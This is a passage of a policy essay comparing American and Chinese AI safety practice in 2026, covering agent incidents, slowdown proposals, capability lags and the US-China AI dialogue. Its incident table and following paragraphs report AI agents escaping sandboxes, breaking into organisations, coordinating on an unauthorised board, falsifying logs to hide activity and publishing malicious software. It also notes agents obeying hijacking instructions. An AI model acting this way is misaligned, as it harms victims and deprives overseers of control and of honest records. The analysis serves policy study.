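| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's agents broke into the company during a hacking test | Hugging Face, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents |
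| Australian health portal | An OpenAI agent breached a government data portal | The Australian government |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Claude models broke into three real organisations | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek's training | Agents got around a block on GitHub and brought down internal systems | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3, August | The model got around a sandbox at UK AISI | Outside researchers |

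In the Hugging Face case, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity. Anthropic blamed its own incidents on badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

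These were failures of practice, since both companies had meant to keep their agents contained. It is harder to say whether American practice is worse than Chinese. American companies may also have had more incidents because their models are better at hacking or because they run more agents, and the public may hear about more of their incidents.

A company's incident count depends heavily on how much testing it does. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organisations all began in tests of AI models. A company that never gives its agents a hacking test cannot have one go wrong, so comparing companies by incident count can make the most diligent testers look careless.

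The absence of a Chinese case like the Hugging Face break-in does not show that Chinese companies take more care. The American cases in the table involve five outside victims, and DeepSeek's founder estimated that China has 5% as much computing power as America. If that estimate is right, break-ins rise in proportion to computing power, and companies in both countries are equally careful, the expected number of victims in Chinese cases would be 0.25, with a 78% chance of seeing none. This calculation is rough, because computing power is a crude measure of how many agents a company runs.

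Ability matters too, because an agent inclined to cheat still has to find a way out of its environment. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites UK AISI research finding that every model tested would sometimes cheat to achieve an objective. If the inclination is that common, differences in hacking skill could explain much of the difference in the damage models cause.

A victim revealed one of the three American cases and a foreign government revealed another, so disclosure by developers explains less than it might seem to. Foreign victims of a Chinese agent could also go public, but they might not know who had attacked them. Hugging Face did not know at first, and a victim might never find out if the developer kept quiet.

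Better evidence could separate these explanations:

| If the main cause is | Investigators should find |
|---|---|
| Worse American practice | More escapes per test run at American companies, even with equally capable models and similar tests |
| More capable American models | Chinese agents that try to escape the same sandbox as often but succeed less |
| More American testing | Similar rates of escape once someone divides incidents by test runs |
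| Fuller American disclosure | Serious Chinese cases in confidential reports that the public never saw |

An independent institute could run the sandbox comparison now, at least with open-weight models. The other comparisons need records that only companies and regulators hold. The available evidence supports ability and the amount of testing as explanations more than it supports worse American practice, but it consists of a handful of cases.

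Neither country's rules would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Chatham House points out that the attack took place in a private research environment, at a stage before American companies can submit a new model for voluntary government review. China's Interim Measures also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for the industry to coordinate how fast it develops AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Chinese state media replied within two days.

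CNA reported that China Daily called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared them to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" to keep China out of AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody.

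Amodei's own essay gave the Chinese critics some support. In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, he wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He was therefore openly proposing both caution at home and measures to hold China back.

In an editorial on 12 November, China Daily called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Amodei and Altman published further calls for caution on 30 November, and Chinese experts responded that week at a forum in Hong Kong.

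DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* is a Turkish account of the forum. It quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, as saying that development matters above all else. But Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI had already begun to improve itself.

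These experts opposed a general slowdown but did not dismiss the dangers cited in its favor. Gao's restrictions would resemble a capability threshold if regulators wrote them down and tested for them. Gong's aviation comparison also implies stricter oversight than it first seems to, because authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it after an accident.

### Safety as a reason to restrict China

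American officials and analysts also use safety arguments against China. In *Red Lines*, a 2026 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Remler calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to American national security. He examines seven developers and covers military use, hacking, biological weapons, censorship, espionage and economic dependence. He thinks the greatest risks come from the political system that builds and uses the models, though any capable model without good safeguards would pose some of the risks.

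Remler accuses Western researchers of a double standard of their own. He thinks they have concentrated on American models, exaggerated their risks and given Chinese developers a "free pass". As of June, the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. Remler wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release, as well as classified testing and monthly meetings with allies. A month after his paper, the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took a week.

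His evidence supports some claims better than others. He reports that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is a serious weakness, but not every Chinese model shares it. GLM-5.2, for instance, withstood the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. The claim that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of the state rests on Chinese law and politics, and no test of a model could confirm or refute it.

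Existing bans mostly address data rather than dangerous capabilities. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal information, and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices the following month on security grounds. Such measures can keep official documents off a Chinese company's servers, but they do not stop a criminal from downloading the model's weights and using them.

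By July 2026 the American government was reportedly considering a wider ban on Chinese models. Chatham House argues that this would mainly hurt American start-ups, and advises Britain not to copy it. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A ban would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, in which an American company's agents escaped from an American data centre.

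US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, sees ownership as part of AI safety. He told Congress in September that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. That is a reasonable concern about military use and spying, but it is less relevant to accidents, because an AI agent that escapes by mistake can damage a hospital whichever country built it.

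### The "but China" argument

Fear of China also affects how Americans regulate their own companies. Qian uses "but China" for the objection that the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the objection can defeat any regulation.

She argues that people who make the objection often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable abilities. For example:

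- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and a company without advanced chips cannot turn spare power into a better model.
- A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China's surveillance produces a great deal of data, but raw data is of little use in the later stages of training, where companies now make many of their gains.

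Qian makes a good case that these advantages would not let China leap ahead during a short American slowdown, but her answer depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If the American lead is four months, OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have used up more than a tenth of it, assuming that the pause delayed everything and Chinese companies kept working. A year-long pause would be longer than that entire lead, and a large supply of electricity or engineers could matter more over that time.

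### What a motive can and cannot show

Amodei's company could profit from rules that hold back its rivals, and Chinese state media have an interest in discrediting American restrictions. These motives are good reasons to check both sides' claims before believing them, but they do not make the claims false.

A claimant's motive matters more when outsiders cannot fully check the evidence. If Anthropic says that a private test revealed a danger, outsiders have to rely partly on the company's honesty, and its commercial interest should make them more cautious. Other people can examine attack logs on a victim's machines, or a weakness in a model that anyone can download. For example, they can measure how often a DeepSeek agent obeys malicious instructions, and Remler's politics do not affect the result.

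Agreement between people with opposite interests is also useful evidence. TC260, a Chinese state committee with no reason to help Anthropic, has described models that evade safeguards and deceive their testers. Xue's remark about self-improvement supports part of Amodei's warning, even though Xue spoke at a forum where the Chinese experts opposed a slowdown.

A person's motives matter more when judging a proposal they make than when judging a factual claim. Someone can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still object to a plan in which three American companies set the pace for everyone. China Daily's complaint that a global framework cannot exclude China is a fair objection to that plan, whatever the newspaper's reasons for making it. Similarly, Chinese models can have real safety gaps, and an American ban could still be the wrong response.

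### Does a weaker model need fewer safeguards?

The argument from capability begins with a principle that Western companies accept, that less capable models need less protection. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model below both capability thresholds needs less protection than one above them. If Chinese models are less capable, Chinese developers may reasonably spend less on containing them, especially when they are short of chips.

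Estimates from 2026 agree that Chinese models are behind, but not by much:

| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January | General ability, Chinese models against the American frontier since 2023 | Seven months behind on average |
| UK AISI | Hacking ability of leading open-weight models | Four to seven months behind closed models |
| CAISI, July | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | Similar to an American model released four months earlier |
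| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 in a simulated company network | Reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. Qian relies on the same index when she says China is not close to catching up. The result for Kimi K3 does not convert neatly into a gap in months, but it gives a better idea of what the model could do to a real victim.

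A model can trail the leader and still be dangerous. If models become dangerous at 50 points on some scale, the best Chinese model is dangerous at 60 even if the best American one scores 90. Remler makes this argument when he recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do instead of how far they trail. He warns that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

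Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but its testers still thought it could attack small, poorly defended companies. Such an attack would harm a small company even if Astra could have done more damage.

#### From September 2026 to the spring of 2027

The lag also gives Chinese developers only limited time. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. UK AISI measured its lag from one model's release to another's, so the count should start from Astra's release. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between about 3 January and 3 April 2027.

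A developer would need to act sooner than that. If it takes two months to test a model, improve its safeguards and decide whether to publish the weights, the work would have to start between early November 2026 and early February 2027. The starting date had already passed by December for a developer at the short end of the range.

Several things could change these dates. The estimated lag is based on earlier models, and Astra was an unusually large step forward in hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, so Chinese developers may need longer to match the hardest skills. Tighter American chip controls could slow them down further. But a Chinese company could have a stronger unreleased model. UK AISI's estimate also covers hacking but not biology.

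The argument therefore supports lighter safeguards for a model that tests have shown to be below a threshold, but not skipping the tests, since a developer that has not measured its model does not know how much time it has before the model reaches that threshold. Being behind also makes preparation easier. OpenAI has published its thresholds and described the tests that put Astra over one of them, so a Chinese developer can run similar tests without first working out what to look for.

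Open weights weaken the argument further. A developer cannot recall them, so a less capable open model may need more testing before release than a more capable closed one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

If Chinese models reach Astra's level in 2027, each government will have an interest in knowing what the other country's developers tested. The two governments have begun to talk, but mostly about subjects other than testing.

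Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, collected in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

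Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

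#### Shared testing

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods could help Chinese evaluators design better tests, but it would not tell either government what the other's tests had found.

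Governments could go further by sharing test results or by jointly testing a model, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. None of the announcements up to the Shenzhen summit provided for either. Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would address the largest gap in Chinese rules, and in American ones too, since no federal law requires testing before release.

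Joint tests would be easiest with open-weight models, because each government can already download them and neither would have to reveal secrets. The two sides could start by running the same biology or hacking test on Kimi K3 and an American open model, then comparing their scores. Closed models would be much harder to test jointly, because OpenAI is unlikely to let a Chinese institute test Astra with its safeguards off.

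#### The incident channel

The channel for incidents is further along, although the governments have not said what they will report through it. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could meet Triolo's threshold if the victim were Chinese, but might not meet Chan's.

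Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. China's existing reporting rule does not specifically cover agents that escape control. California's law sends reports to the state, so the federal government could still hear of an incident too late to warn Beijing.

Competition over chips could also disrupt the talks. Washington announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips days before the Shenzhen summit, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The two sides still set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN, and were continuing to prepare it within the trade talks. That arrangement involves senior leaders in the dialogue and gives it regular meetings, but it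 also means a dispute over tariffs or chips could delay work on testing.
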